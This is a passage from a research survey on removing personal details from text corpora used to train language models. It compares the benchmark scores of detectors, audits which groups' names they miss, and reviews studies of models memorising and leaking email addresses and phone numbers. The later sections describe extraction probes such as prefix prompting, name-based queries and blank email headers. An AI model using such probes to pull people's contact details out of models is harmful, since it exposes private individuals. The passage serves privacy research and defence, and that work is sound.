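Large general-purpose models do better than either. For *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) generated 13,427 documents in 25 languages containing 51 types of detail, and ran five detectors on 1,000 of the documents. They scored each detector under three matching rules. The table shows results under the loosest rule, which accepts any overlap with the right span, and the strictest, which requires an exact match.

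| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| GLiNER, an earlier relative of GLiNER2-PII | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are no longer OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, so current ones may do even better. But running a large model over a whole corpus is expensive. Vats and colleagues used only 1,000 of their documents, mainly because of cost, and a scholarly corpus has tens of millions.

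Brynjólfsson and colleagues also compared detectors with people. They hand-labelled 200 documents, about half of them based on real ones, and devised a measure that ignores the cases people disagree about. Roughly, it is

R-Score = sensitive details covered / (sensitive details present + penalties for wrong marks).

A detector that covers eight of ten sensitive details and marks two harmless phrases scores 8 / (10 + 2) = 0.67, while its F1 would be 0.80. Details whose sensitivity depends on context usually don't lower the score, whether the detector masks them cleanly or leaves them alone. This measure therefore suits published authors' names better than F1 does, since someone building a training dataset could reasonably mask or keep them. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, the best GLiNER model 0.47 and large models with editing tools 0.71 on average. On the 48 documents also given to human participants,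 Privacy Filter scored 0.64, the participants' majority decisions 0.77 and GPT-5.4 0.81.

### Why the scores differ

Privacy Filter's overall F1 ranges from 0.97 in OpenAI's test to 0.17 under exact matching in REDACT. Some of the gap reflects differences in difficulty, but much of it comes from how the researchers counted.

The AI4Privacy benchmark in Uppala's table is PII-Masking-300k, the dataset OpenAI also used. OpenAI reports a score of 0.960 when counting tokens and 0.926 when counting spans, while Uppala reports 0.855. He used a sample of 2,000 texts and doesn't mention cleaning the labels, which may explain most of the remaining gap.

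Reported scores on SPY vary by a similar amount. OpenAI reports 0.545 by token, Uppala reports 0.45 to 0.46 by exact span, and Zaratiana and colleagues report 0.36 to 0.39. Zaratiana and colleagues also require a match to have the right type of personal detail, whereas Uppala mentions only its position.

In REDACT, Privacy Filter's F1 fell by two thirds when the rule changed from any overlap to an exact match, while the scores of the two large models hardly changed. One likely cause is that the filter sometimes includes the space before a name in its span, as Sadani and Kumar found. Under exact matching, " Jane Young" counts as a miss, although the name is gone from the text. Another likely cause is that REDACT labels a full name, and the first name and surname within it, as three separate items, and a single span can match only one of them exactly.

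For privacy, counting any overlap as a detection is a better guide than requiring an exact match, but it can overstate how much the filter removes. If the filter marks only "Jane", the name counts as detected but the surname stays in the text.

Many errors are also disagreements about what to mark. SPY labels only the details of the person asking the question, so the filter loses precision whenever it marks somebody else, such as a doctor. OpenAI showed how much of the loss came from rules like this by training the filter on part of SPY:

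| Share of SPY's training data | Precision | Recall | F1, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | 0.795 | 0.545 |
| 1% | 0.888 | 0.871 | 0.879 |
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |

The filter could already find names before this training, so the gain in precision probably came largely from learning whose names to mark. Recall rose too, partly because the filter learned to recognize the unusual account numbers in SPY.

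*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) is an extreme case of label mismatch. It merged ten existing datasets and tested eight systems, not including Privacy Filter. Presidio did best, with an F1 of only 0.14. But about a quarter of the labelled items were financial reporting terms such as revenue, which a privacy tool has no reason to find, and the category for people also included gender, age, height and eye colour. Jha gives Presidio zero for IP addresses and says it does not cover them, although the builders of Common Corpus used Presidio to find them. Presidio's F1 of 0.13 on email addresses is also hard to reconcile with the 99% precision that Subramani and colleagues measured on web pages. These scores are therefore weak evidence about how well Presidio works.

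Synthetic test data can make a detector look better than it is, especially if its developers trained it on similar text. Zaratiana and colleagues avoided PII-Masking-300k because the makers of several public detectors had trained on it. Privacy Filter still had an F1 of only 0.587 and a recall of 0.627 when Sadani and Kumar tested it on 100 synthetic forms that came with the model, such as payslips, tax forms and bank statements. Dates caused 44.5% of the false alarms, and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses.

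After the software replaced everything the filter marked, 24.9% of the true details remained in the text word for word. This is less than the 37% that the recall figure implies, probably because the filter masked parts of some details. The share was the same whether the software inserted placeholders or surrogates, since neither can replace a detail the filter misses.

### Email addresses, names and scripts

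Emails are usually easier than names, because their form hardly varies between countries. Uppala gives an average F1 of 0.78 for emails and 0.40 for names, but these averages don't match the scores he lists for five datasets:

| Benchmark | Names | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.777 | 0.969 |
| Kiji, English | 0.394 | 0.975 |
| Gretel, English | 0.795 | 0.659 |
| SPY, medical | 0.406 | 0.504 |
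| SPY, legal | 0.453 | 0.459 |

The simple averages for these five are 0.71 for emails and 0.57 for names, a much smaller gap. The filter did better on names than on emails in financial documents, and equally well on both in legal questions. The low email scores on SPY are probably another effect of its rule, which counts a flagged address as a false alarm unless it belongs to the questioner.

Results by language look far worse, but they depend even more on the test. Uppala measured names in encyclopedia and news text, while OpenAI measured all kinds of detail in synthetic texts its own models generated. Where the two did not test the same language, the table pairs languages that share a script.

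| Script | Uppala, names only | OpenAI, all details |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | Portuguese 0.07 | Portuguese 0.933 |
| Devanagari | Hindi 0.268 | Hindi 0.886 |
| Bengali | Bengali 0.198 | Bengali 0.863 |
| Chinese | Chinese 0.138 | Chinese 0.917 |
| Arabic | Persian 0.038 | Arabic 0.878 |
| Cyrillic | Ukrainian 0.027 | Russian 0.895 |

Uppala describes the filter as collapsing on Arabic and Cyrillic script, but his evidence is one language for each script, and neither is Arabic or Russian. The filter did almost as badly on Portuguese (0.07) and Italian (0.05), which use Latin script, so script can't be the whole explanation. Uppala also tested whether the filter fails when its tokenizer cuts words into many pieces. This doesn't seem to be the cause, because Persian words break into fewer pieces than Hindi ones, yet the filter scores much lower on Persian. He suspects that the training data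 covered some languages poorly, but OpenAI has not published enough about the data to check this.

Part of the gap may come from OpenAI's distinction between private and public people. Encyclopedias and news mostly name public figures, whom the filter should leave alone. Uppala counts every person in this text as private, so a name that the filter correctly leaves in place counts as a miss. His English result fits this explanation, with a recall of only 0.28 and a fairly high precision of 0.68. The distinction doesn't explain why the Ukrainian result is so much worse than the English one, so the filter itself is probably weaker in some languages.

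A fairer test would use private details in real documents in each language. REDACT comes closer than Uppala's benchmarks, since it includes private details in Arabic and Russian, but its documents are synthetic and the detectors were tested on only 40 in each language.

### What the tests imply for scholarly papers

None of these benchmarks contains scholarly papers. REDACT covers twelve domains, including healthcare, law and education, but not research publications. PIIBench draws on Wikipedia, news, company filings and synthetic text. RedactionBench has an "academic" category, but it consists of student paperwork such as transcripts, course syllabuses and grade appeals. The datasets in Uppala's study and the SPY documents used for GLiNER2-PII contain no papers either.

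OpenAI tested the filter on personal details with and without an introductory phrase such as "my home landline number." These tests are the most relevant evidence because names in a byline or reference list also appear without such a phrase.

| Detail | Recall with a clue before it | Recall with no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.994 | 0.885 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.962 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.318 |

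For names without a clue, precision was 0.782. If these rates held for a reference list with 100 names, the filter would miss 11 or 12 of them and wrongly mark about 25 other words or phrases. This estimate assumes that the filter treats cited authors as private people and that the text is clean, but PDF extraction often breaks lines in the wrong places. When OpenAI put line breaks inside details, precision fell to 0.453 and recall was 0.812. In one example, the filter mistook two pieces of a broken LinkedIn address for two people. The code link with Omar Rahimi's name could break in the same way.

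In a set of 85 examples, the filter found 97.6% of email addresses and URLs written with words or brackets instead of symbols, such as "jane [at] uni [dot] edu". Its precision was only 0.561. The simple email pattern would miss addresses written this way. OpenAI did not report testing the filter on shared addresses like `{jane, omar}@uni.edu`.

A builder could reduce these errors by labelling some papers and training a detector on them. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa, a general language model, on growing numbers of labelled examples until it overtook Privacy Filter. This took about 100 examples of customer support in French, German or Spanish, 500 of general or financial text and 1,000 of medical text. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa because Uppala accepted any overlap as a match for that model but required exact spans from Privacy Filter. He also did not train Privacy Filter further, although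 OpenAI's results on SPY suggest that it learns quickly.

A few hundred labelled papers may therefore be enough to improve either model considerably, though papers are longer and more varied than these texts. Labellers would also have to decide whether to mask authors, cited researchers and named participants, a question that OpenAI's definition of a private person leaves open.

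## Whose names are missed

A detector with good average recall may still miss some groups' names much more often than others'. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may more often miss names that were rare in its training data or that follow unfamiliar conventions, and Uppala's scores for different languages suggest the same problem. Other researchers have compared groups of names within English text.

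### An audit of three tools in 2022

Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's Data Loss Prevention service, and Presidio with a spaCy model built on RoBERTa, a neural language model. They took 32 messages from real customer-service chats and replaced the name in each with more than 4,000 names, one at a time. Some messages contain clear clues that the word is a name, such as "hi im [name]", while others contain almost none, such as "[name] isle Jake window", which seems to be about airline seats.

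The names came from three sources:

- **Mortgage applications.** These gave 4,200 American first names with the applicants' own statements of race. The researchers kept a name if more than 75% of the people who had it belonged to one group, and then sampled names that were about equally common in the census. Asian and Pacific Islander names were too rare for this, so they got a separate comparison with equally rare White-associated names.
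- **New York City birth records from 2011 to 2018.** These gave first names with the mother's race and the baby's sex.
- **The United States Congress.** Its members supplied full names.

The table gives the false-negative rate in percent, which is the share of names that each tool missed.

| Source | Group | Presidio | Google | Amazon | Names tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages, first set | Black | 29.5 | 18.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
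| | Hispanic | 24.7 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 172 |
| | White | 20.0 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 1,000 |
| Mortgages, second set | Asian and Pacific Islander | 29.2 | 51.2 | 38.2 | 441 |
| | White | 25.8 | 18.6 | 25.3 | 1,000 |
| Births | Asian and Pacific Islander | 22.0 | 43.6 | 21.3 | 165 |
| | Black | 32.6 | 56.3 | 28.9 | 226 |
| | Hispanic | 21.2 | 34.2 | 20.1 | 389 |
| | White | 25.9 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 592 |
| Congress | Asian and Pacific Islander | 11.7 | 12.1 | 23.0 | 16 |
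| | Black | 9.5 | 9.7 | 15.2 | 56 |
| | Hispanic | 9.4 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 48 |
| | White or other | 7.7 | 6.7 | 12.1 | 419 |

In the second mortgage set, Google's tool missed Asian and Pacific Islander names 2.75 times as often as White-associated names that were about equally common. Amazon's gap was smaller but statistically significant, and Presidio's was not significant. In the birth records, all three tools did worst on Black-associated names. The first mortgage set shows no such pattern, but it has only 20 Black-associated names, so one name makes up 5% of the group.

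Differences by gender were mostly small. Google missed 39.8% of girls' names in the birth records and 33.1% of boys', Amazon missed boys' names slightly more often than girls', and Presidio missed both at about the same rate. The gap was widest when race and gender were combined, with Google missing 62.8% of Black girls' names and 25.2% of White boys'.

The tools did much better on the names of members of Congress, partly because a first name and surname are easier to recognise together. Politicians' names are also common in the news stories that many taggers train on, so other people's full names may be harder to find.

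The miss rate depended even more on the wording of the message than on the group. Averaged over names, it ranged from 6% on the easiest message to 100% on the hardest. The results also reflect distinctive names more than the people in each group. Only 21 of the mortgage names counted as Black-associated, probably because many Black Americans have first names that are also common in other groups.

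### Audits since then

Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, repeated the exercise with nine tools and much longer texts. They filled 100 hospital discharge notes, averaging about 13,000 characters, with first and last names from 16 sets that differed by race, gender, popularity and decade. This gave 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names.

The last two columns of the table show how much recall varies between groups. Each gives the average distance, in percentage points, between a group's recall and the recall for all groups together.

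| Tool | Recall | Precision | Gap by race | Gap by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flair | 0.974 | 0.920 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 0.960 | 0.664 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| NeuroNER | 0.944 | 0.946 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 0.925 | 0.923 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Stanza | 0.881 | 0.678 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Google | 0.869 | 0.609 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Philter | 0.794 | 0.227 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| MIST | 0.751 | 0.474 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
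| spaCy | 0.629 | 0.917 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Flair and NeuroNER differ by only three points in recall, but NeuroNER's racial gap is more than seven times as large. If one of the four racial groups accounted for all of NeuroNER's gap, its recall would be 12 points below the others'. The rule-based Philter has no racial gap, but it misses a fifth of all names, and most of what it marks is not a name.

The three commercial services again did worse on Black- and Asian-associated names than on White- and Hispanic-associated ones. On average, the nine tools also found the rarest White-associated names more often than moderately common Asian-associated ones. The gender gap never exceeded 1.3 points.

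*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri et al., 2026) tested newer models on hospital notes. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on 1,000 notes with invented American identifiers, and its recall on similar notes was 0.99. When they replaced the identifiers with invented ones from other countries, recall fell to 0.83 for French, 0.80 for Mandarin and Hindi, 0.77 for Spanish and 0.75 for Bengali. These scores include addresses, phone numbers and other details, so names may account for only part of the drop. In a separate test on names, scores for men's and women's names differed by less than five points for almost every model.

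California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from police reports without names or mentions of race, since a name can reveal a suspect's race. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) ran several tools over 1,067 real police reports and counted those with at least one name left. Presidio left a name in 71.3% of them, Privacy Filter in 66.6%, and OpenAI's GABRIEL, running on GPT-5.4, in 22.8%. The researchers' own tool, which gives GPT-4.1 detailed instructions for police reports, left a name in 2.1%. They had improved those instructions using errors from the same reports, so the rate on new reports may be somewhat higher. They did not measure whose names the tools missed.

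### What an average recall hides

Suppose that a corpus contains a million mentions of names from each of two groups, and that a tagger has a recall of 95% for group A and 80% for group B. The average is

(0.95 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.875,

almost the same as the 87% that Cohen and colleagues measured for their Flair tagger. But the tagger leaves 50,000 of group A's mentions in the text and 200,000 of group B's. A person in group B is four times as exposed as one in group A, and four out of five surviving mentions belong to group B.

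Overall recall is even higher if group B is small. If group B makes up a tenth of the mentions, overall recall is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 93.5%, but the system still misses 20% of group B's mentions.

The gap measure in the table above can also mislead. It is 7.5 points for the two equal groups. With a better tagger that had a recall of 99% for group A and 96% for group B, the gap would be only 1.5 points, but group B's names would still remain in the text four times as often as group A's.

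If a paper mentions somebody five times and the tagger's errors are independent, the tagger misses the name at least once in 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% of cases for group A and 1 − 0.80⁵ = 67% for group B. The ratio between the two groups' rates falls from four for a single mention to about three, but two thirds of group B are now exposed.

### Why some names are harder to find

When a tagger has rarely or never seen a name in training, it has to rely on the surrounding words. Rarity doesn't fully explain the errors, because taggers in the 2022 audit did worse on Asian-associated names than on equally rare White-associated ones. A tagger trained mostly on English names can still recognize an unfamiliar surname ending in "-son" by its form, but it may not recognize an unfamiliar Vietnamese one. Mansfield and colleagues declined to name a cause because Amazon and Google don't publish their training data.

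The tools are also more likely to miss names that are ordinary words. In the 2022 audit, they missed 42% of first names with another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. Among members of Congress, Young Kim's name was one of the hardest to detect. Xiao and colleagues found the lowest recall for An Dizon and An Son, whose first name is also an English article. They then gave the White, Black and Asian groups first names with other meanings, such as Faith, Ivory and Long. The groups still ranked in the same order for most tools, so double meanings don't explain the differences between them.

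Large language models have the same problem. In a test by Pham and colleagues, GPT-5 mini found 99.6% of popular American first names but only 86% of ambiguous surnames such as Adomite. Most of the models labelled at least a tenth of the ambiguous names as people in some snippets but not in others, so a model could remove such a name from one paragraph of a long paper and leave it in the next.

Short names are harder to detect than long ones. The 2022 miss rate was lowest for names of six or seven letters and rose as names got shorter. Nearly all the hardest names in the second mortgage set had two letters, such as My, In, Do and So.

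Writing names in the Latin alphabet creates many of these short forms. Without its marks, the Vietnamese surname Đỗ becomes "Do", which looks like a verb. One Chinese surname can appear as Zhang, Chang or Cheung, depending on the dialect and the spelling system, so each version appears less often in a tagger's training data. Some authors put the family name first, which can cause errors if the tagger was trained mostly on names in the opposite order.

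Some detectors have trouble with names that contain initials. Vats and colleagues found that Presidio's recall was 0.23 for personal details given in full and 0.02 for shortened ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a social security number. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about 80% of the shortened ones. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of software that sorts job applications, describes a name detector that failed whenever a name had a middle initial. It found no name in "Ada K. Lovelace" because the initial didn't pass its test for whether a name was continuing, and it would have the same problem with "P. K. Osei".

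Lists lack the surrounding words that help a tagger recognize names, and capital letters are less useful there too. A capital letter in the middle of an ordinary sentence is a good sign of a name, but in a byline or reference list, journals, universities and cities are also capitalized, and some journals print authors' names entirely in capitals. The two hospital notes on which Xiao and colleagues' tools did worst contained long medication histories, with names scattered among drugs and dates. Without context, a tagger has to rely on how familiar a name looks, so the gaps between groups are probably wider in a reference list than in a paragraph.

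### People thanked in acknowledgements

Taggers handle acknowledgements more easily than lists because acknowledgements are written in sentences. Smirnova and Mayr trained Flair taggers to find six kinds of entity in acknowledgements: individuals, funding agencies, grant numbers, universities, corporations and a mixed category that includes projects and conferences. Their texts came from Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and covered oceanography, economics, social science and computer science.

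The smallest training set had 29 sentences. With these, their main tagger reached an F1 of 0.80 for individuals. Another Flair model, which can use the meaning of the label "person", reached 0.86 without any training on acknowledgements. The main tagger then learned from larger sets, with these F1 scores:

| Entity | 339 sentences | 784 sentences | 1,148 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.975 |
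| Grant numbers | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.936 |
| Universities | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.734 |
| Funding agencies | 0.760 | 0.731 | 0.751 |
| Mixed | 0.650 | 0.605 | 0.662 |
| Corporations | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.632 |

A few hundred sentences were enough to train the tagger, and more than tripling the number did not clearly improve the results. The tagger trained on 339 sentences missed 5 of the 295 individuals in the test set. Scores for organisations were lower, partly because the same organisation can be both a university and a funder.

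The score for individuals may be too high. To save time, Smirnova and Mayr had an existing Flair model label the people first, and a single annotator then corrected its mistakes by hand. If the model missed a name and the annotator did not notice, a tagger that missed the same name would not be penalized.

The test also reveals little about how well the tagger finds different groups of names. The first three sets came mainly from European institutions. The researchers built the largest by adding acknowledgements from papers with Indian affiliations, hoping to recognise Indian funders better, but they kept the same test sentences. If the tagger became better at finding Indian names, this test would barely show it.

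### Training on more varied names

The obvious remedy is to train taggers on a wider range of names. Xiao and colleagues tried this with spaCy and NeuroNER. They inserted either 160 names drawn evenly from their 16 sets or 160 very popular names into 1,000 texts. The texts were either hospital notes or Wikipedia articles. They tested the taggers on different names from the same 16 sets. The table gives the results for spaCy, with the gaps in percentage points as before.

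| Training text | Names | Recall | Gap by race | Gap by popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 0.623 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Hospital notes | Varied | 0.950 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Hospital notes | Popular | 0.737 | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Wikipedia | Varied | 0.830 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Wikipedia | Popular | 0.492 | 5.9 | 32.6 |

Varied names in hospital notes worked best. Popular names in hospital notes raised average recall by 11 points but more than tripled the racial gap, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen only an improvement. Varied names in Wikipedia articles also widened the racial gap. Removing names from papers would therefore require labelled papers as well as varied names.

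Even the best version left a racial gap in miss rates of 2.4 points, almost as large as before training. Training cut the tagger's average miss rate from 38% of names to 5%, so the gap went from a small fraction of that average to about half of it. NeuroNER's racial gap fell further, from 4.4 points to 1.9.

A tagger may not need examples from every naming tradition. Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on notes with identifiers from several countries and tested it on notes with identifiers from a country they had left out. Recall was 0.98 or higher for all five languages that had been difficult before. The identifiers came from Faker, which CuratorKIT also uses. Faker draws on fixed lists that are short for some languages. Real names are more varied, so the gain on them may be smaller.

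Large language models need less special training but are slow to run. Llama 70B had a recall of at least 0.95 for all five languages after seeing one example, though it masked too much. It processed about ten words a second on two graphics processors, so 40 million papers of 4,000 words each would take about 500 years. BERT processes about 2,000 words a second on one processor and would take two and a half years, or nine days on a hundred processors.

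Better instructions help large models too. Pham and colleagues warned the models that strange words might be names and gave them an example very similar to the test cases. Recall on the difficult names rose from 86% to 92% for GPT-5 mini and from 78% to 95% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still did better on popular names. A corpus builder also would not know in advance which kind of example to give.

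### Searching for the authors by name

Missed names are usually easier to find in papers than in police reports or web pages, because a database such as Semantic Scholar already lists each paper's authors. A builder can look up that list, generate the usual forms of each name ("Jane Young", "Young, J.", "J.Y.") and search the paper for them. The search should ignore accents, line breaks and the superscript numbers that PDF extraction leaves behind. It finds the surname Do as easily as Young because it doesn't rely on a model to recognize names.

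In the fictional paper about night shifts, this search finds six of the twelve names: the three in the byline and the three sets of initials. The imaginary tagger in the first section missed only those initials, so the two together find all twelve. The search could also look for authors' names inside addresses and links, which would catch `{jane, omar}@uni.edu` and the code link with Omar Rahimi's name.

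Walia and colleagues' tool for police reports similarly keeps a list of the people it has already found and gives it to the language model with each new document in a case, mainly so that each person always gets the same placeholder. But the list comes from the model's own output, so it leaves out anyone the model never detects.

Author lists could also make recall much easier to measure. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* used 300 CVs whose owners' names were known, so what the redaction software had left could be checked automatically. This check uncovered the fault with middle initials, and once that was fixed the software removed 96.6% of surnames. A corpus builder could likewise run a tagger over a million papers and compare the output with the author lists. This would show how often the tagger misses bylines, and whether it misses short or unusual names more often, without anyone labelling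 text by hand.

The search has trouble with some of the same names as the taggers. If a surname is also an ordinary word, such as Young, Do, So or An, only the full name is safe to look for, so a later mention of "Young's code" has to stay in the text. Initials can be ambiguous too. "OR" might be Omar Rahimi, but in a medical paper it usually means "odds ratio".

Databases also contain errors, and some give only initials for first names. An author may appear as Cheung in the database and Zhang in the paper, or may have changed surname since publication. Names with several spellings in the Latin alphabet are the most likely to fail to match, and taggers often miss these names too.

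A search based on the author list also misses everyone else named in the paper. GROBID can extract the names of cited researchers from the reference list, and a second search could then remove Brown and Petrova from the text. But no database lists study participants, so only a tagger could find Ada Flynn.

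## Email addresses and author names that models memorise

Some names and email addresses will stay in the text whatever tools a corpus builder combines. This matters most if a model trained on the text can repeat them to people who have never seen the original document. Researchers usually test for such memorisation by giving a model the words that came just before an address in its training corpus and checking whether it continues with the same address.

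### Addresses that Pythia returned word for word

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) ran this test on six Pythia models in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. Pythia is a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public corpus of web pages, research papers, patents, code and other text.

The researchers first needed details that they knew to be real, so they wrote a detector called R&R ("regexes and rules"), which improves on the patterns that Elazar and colleagues used on peS2o. It looks for email addresses, IP addresses and North American phone numbers, then discards likely false alarms. For example, it ignores a number if a word such as "grant", "doi" or "patent" appears in the 20 characters before it, and it checks that a phone number has a valid area code. About 30% of the strings that R&R marked as phone numbers were correct, compared with almost none for the older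 patterns. It also did significantly better on email addresses.

The researchers checked the details R&R had marked by hand and kept the 483 that were real. The published percentages imply that these were 214 email addresses, 127 IP addresses and 142 phone numbers. The researchers then gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and had it continue by always picking the most likely next token. The table shows how many details each model reproduced exactly.

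| Parameters | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) | All (of 483) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 410 million | 18 | 9 | 5 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 27 | 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 1.4 billion | 35 | 15 | 3 | 53 |
| 2.8 billion | 42 | 18 | 2 | 62 |
| 6.9 billion | 42 | 18 | 6 | 66 |

Pythia-6.9b returned 13.6% of the details word for word, and the smallest model returned 2.7%. For email addresses alone, the rate rose from 2.3% to 19.6%, but it stopped rising at 2.8 billion parameters. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 19.6% is about 15% to 25%. The researchers also sampled five kinds of source separately, so these rates don't describe the Pile as a whole.

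A model can also reveal part of an address. Pythia-6.9b returned the correct domain, the part after the @, for 30.8% of the email addresses and the correct username for 26.2%. To measure partial matches, Subramani and colleagues used a score of

1 − (edits needed to correct the output) / (length of the true string).

If a model writes `jana@uni.edu` instead of `jane@uni.edu`, one of twelve characters is wrong and the score is 0.92.

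This score rose with prompt length, but even with 10-token prompts it averaged 0.34 for the largest model. According to the paper's abstract, more training goes with more memorisation, but the score showed no visible change over the range tested, from 70,000 training steps to the full 143,000. Stopping training halfway would therefore not improve privacy by this measure.

### Guessing an address from a name

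Returning the right address doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Suppose somebody gives a model this line from the fictional paper about night shifts:

`P. K. Osei, Harrow Bay Hospital. Correspondence:`

The real address is `p.osei@harrowbay.example`. A model that had never seen the paper could produce it, because many addresses consist of an initial, a surname and the name of an institution.

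Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of an address the prompt already gives away. Their measure, the overlap cue, ignores capitals, spaces, punctuation and the ending of the domain. It then finds the longest run of characters that the prompt shares with each part of the address:

- The username becomes `posei`. The prompt contains `osei`, which is 4 of its 5 characters, so this part scores 0.8.
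- The domain becomes `harrowbay`. The prompt contains all 9 characters, so this part scores 1.
- The cue is the average weighted by length, (5 × 0.8 + 9 × 1) / 14 = 0.93.

If Osei's address were `pko7731@hbh-mail.example`, the prompt would share only `pko` with the username and a single letter with the domain. The cue would be (3 + 1) / 14 = 0.29, and if a model returned this address, it would almost certainly have been in the training data.

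The researchers tested three multilingual models on web pages in 32 languages from the models' training corpus. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. The largest model, mGPT3-13B, returned 527 email addresses, or 1.08% of those tested. The average cue score was 0.90 for the addresses it returned and 0.50 for those it didn't.

When Luo and colleagues counted only prompts with a cue below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. The few remaining cases included one Belarusian email address that shared nothing with its prompt and one English phone number with a cue of 0.20, both returned by the largest model. Most of the phone numbers that model returned were French, and the prompts often contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed in one or two digits.

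The strongest evidence for guessing comes from 16,826 test cases with addresses that the models had not seen in training. At each level of cue, the models returned these addresses about as often as ones from the training corpus, so having seen an address added little to what they could work out from the prompt.

A high cue doesn't prove that a model guessed, however. Osei's address could be `p.osei`, `posei` or `peter.osei`, and the cue would be high even if a model had memorised the right one. The control discards such cases along with the guesses. It also works poorly on papers. Names and institutions usually appear directly above the contact line, so nearly every address on a first page has a high cue.

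### Why the two results differ

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, used a different control on the same Pythia models and the Pile. He took 300 documents with an email address and 200 with a phone number, gave the model the text before the address or number, and sampled 32 continuations instead of taking only the most likely one. He then repeated the query with unrelated text, and counted a leak only if the model returned the address or number after the original text but not after the unrelated text.

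With this control, Pythia-6.9B still leaked 83 of the 500 details (16.6%). It leaked 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers. The rate was 35.8% for details in code and 12.1% for details in prose.

Maricato's control rules out addresses that a model writes whatever the prompt, such as a well-known support address. It doesn't rule out guessing an address from the person's name, because the unrelated text lacks that name too. Luo and colleagues found that models can often reproduce details from outside their training data when the cue is strong, contrary to Maricato's argument that they can't do so by chance. Phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation because nobody can work one out from a name, although a similar number nearby can still help a model guess.

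The table compares the shares of email addresses that the models returned.

| Test | Model | What the model received | Addresses returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues | Pythia-6.9b | Up to 80 tokens before the address | 19.6% |
| Maricato | Pythia-6.9B | Text before the address, 32 attempts | 21.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT3-13B | 100 tokens before the address | 1.08% |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | Text before addresses in Enron emails | 0.95% |
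| Luo and colleagues | mGPT3-13B | The person's name, sometimes with a phone number | 0.06% |

GPT-J was also trained on the Pile, which includes emails from the bankrupt company Enron, and it is nearly as large as Pythia-6.9b. Yet its rate was about a twentieth of Pythia's, so the choice of documents and the details of the test must matter a great deal. For instance, Luo and colleagues allowed only 15 new tokens, which may cut off a long address. The Pythia samples also included code, where the same author's address may appear at the top of hundreds of files.

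None of these tests measured email addresses in papers separately. At the 19.6% rate, a model could return about 82,000 of the roughly 418,000 addresses left in peS2o, and at the 1.08% rate, about 4,500. Maricato's test on longer passages suggests a low figure. He measured how much of a document's next 64 tokens Pythia-2.8B could reproduce, and compared documents from its training corpus with similar documents outside it. The model did much better on training documents from GitHub, a code-sharing site, but no better on arXiv papers it was trained on. However, some models trained on peS2o are much larger than Pythia-2.8B and may memorise more.

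### Asking without the original text

Prompting a model with the words before an address is a good test of memorisation, but it poorly represents an attack on researchers, because anyone who has the first page of Osei's paper can read his address there. The leak matters more if the page has since disappeared, or if a person can get the address by asking the model for it.

Luo and colleagues tried prompts such as "The email of Jane Young is", with real names from the corpus. mGPT3-13B answered correctly in 0.06% of cases. Of those correct addresses, 83% were at Gmail, and most combined the first name and surname, so a person could guess them without a model. University addresses are often just as regular, so deleting Osei's address from a corpus does little to hide it if his name and hospital remain.

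Older tests on Enron emails have the same weakness. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used set of 3,333 people from these emails and found only 404 different domains. Thirty domains covered 45% of the people, and usernames followed a few patterns, so a model that had learned the common domains could often complete an address. The researchers cut the set to one person per domain. They also found that querying a model repeatedly with varied prompts could raise the number of leaked details up to fivefold, so tests that query only once can underestimate the risk.

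An attacker can also prompt a model for email addresses without naming a person. Luo and colleagues had their models write 20,000 texts listing personal email addresses in each language, and the largest model produced only 140 real ones. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-J-6B produced more addresses from fewer prompts. The model was given a blank email header, with nothing after "From:", "To:" and "Subject:", 5,000 times. On average, its replies contained 374 different addresses from the Enron emails in the training data.

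The blank header probably works better because it looks like the start of a training document, and the same Enron addresses occur in many messages. A prompt laid out like a paper's first page might extract researchers' addresses in a similar way, but none of these studies tested one.

### Removing names before fine-tuning

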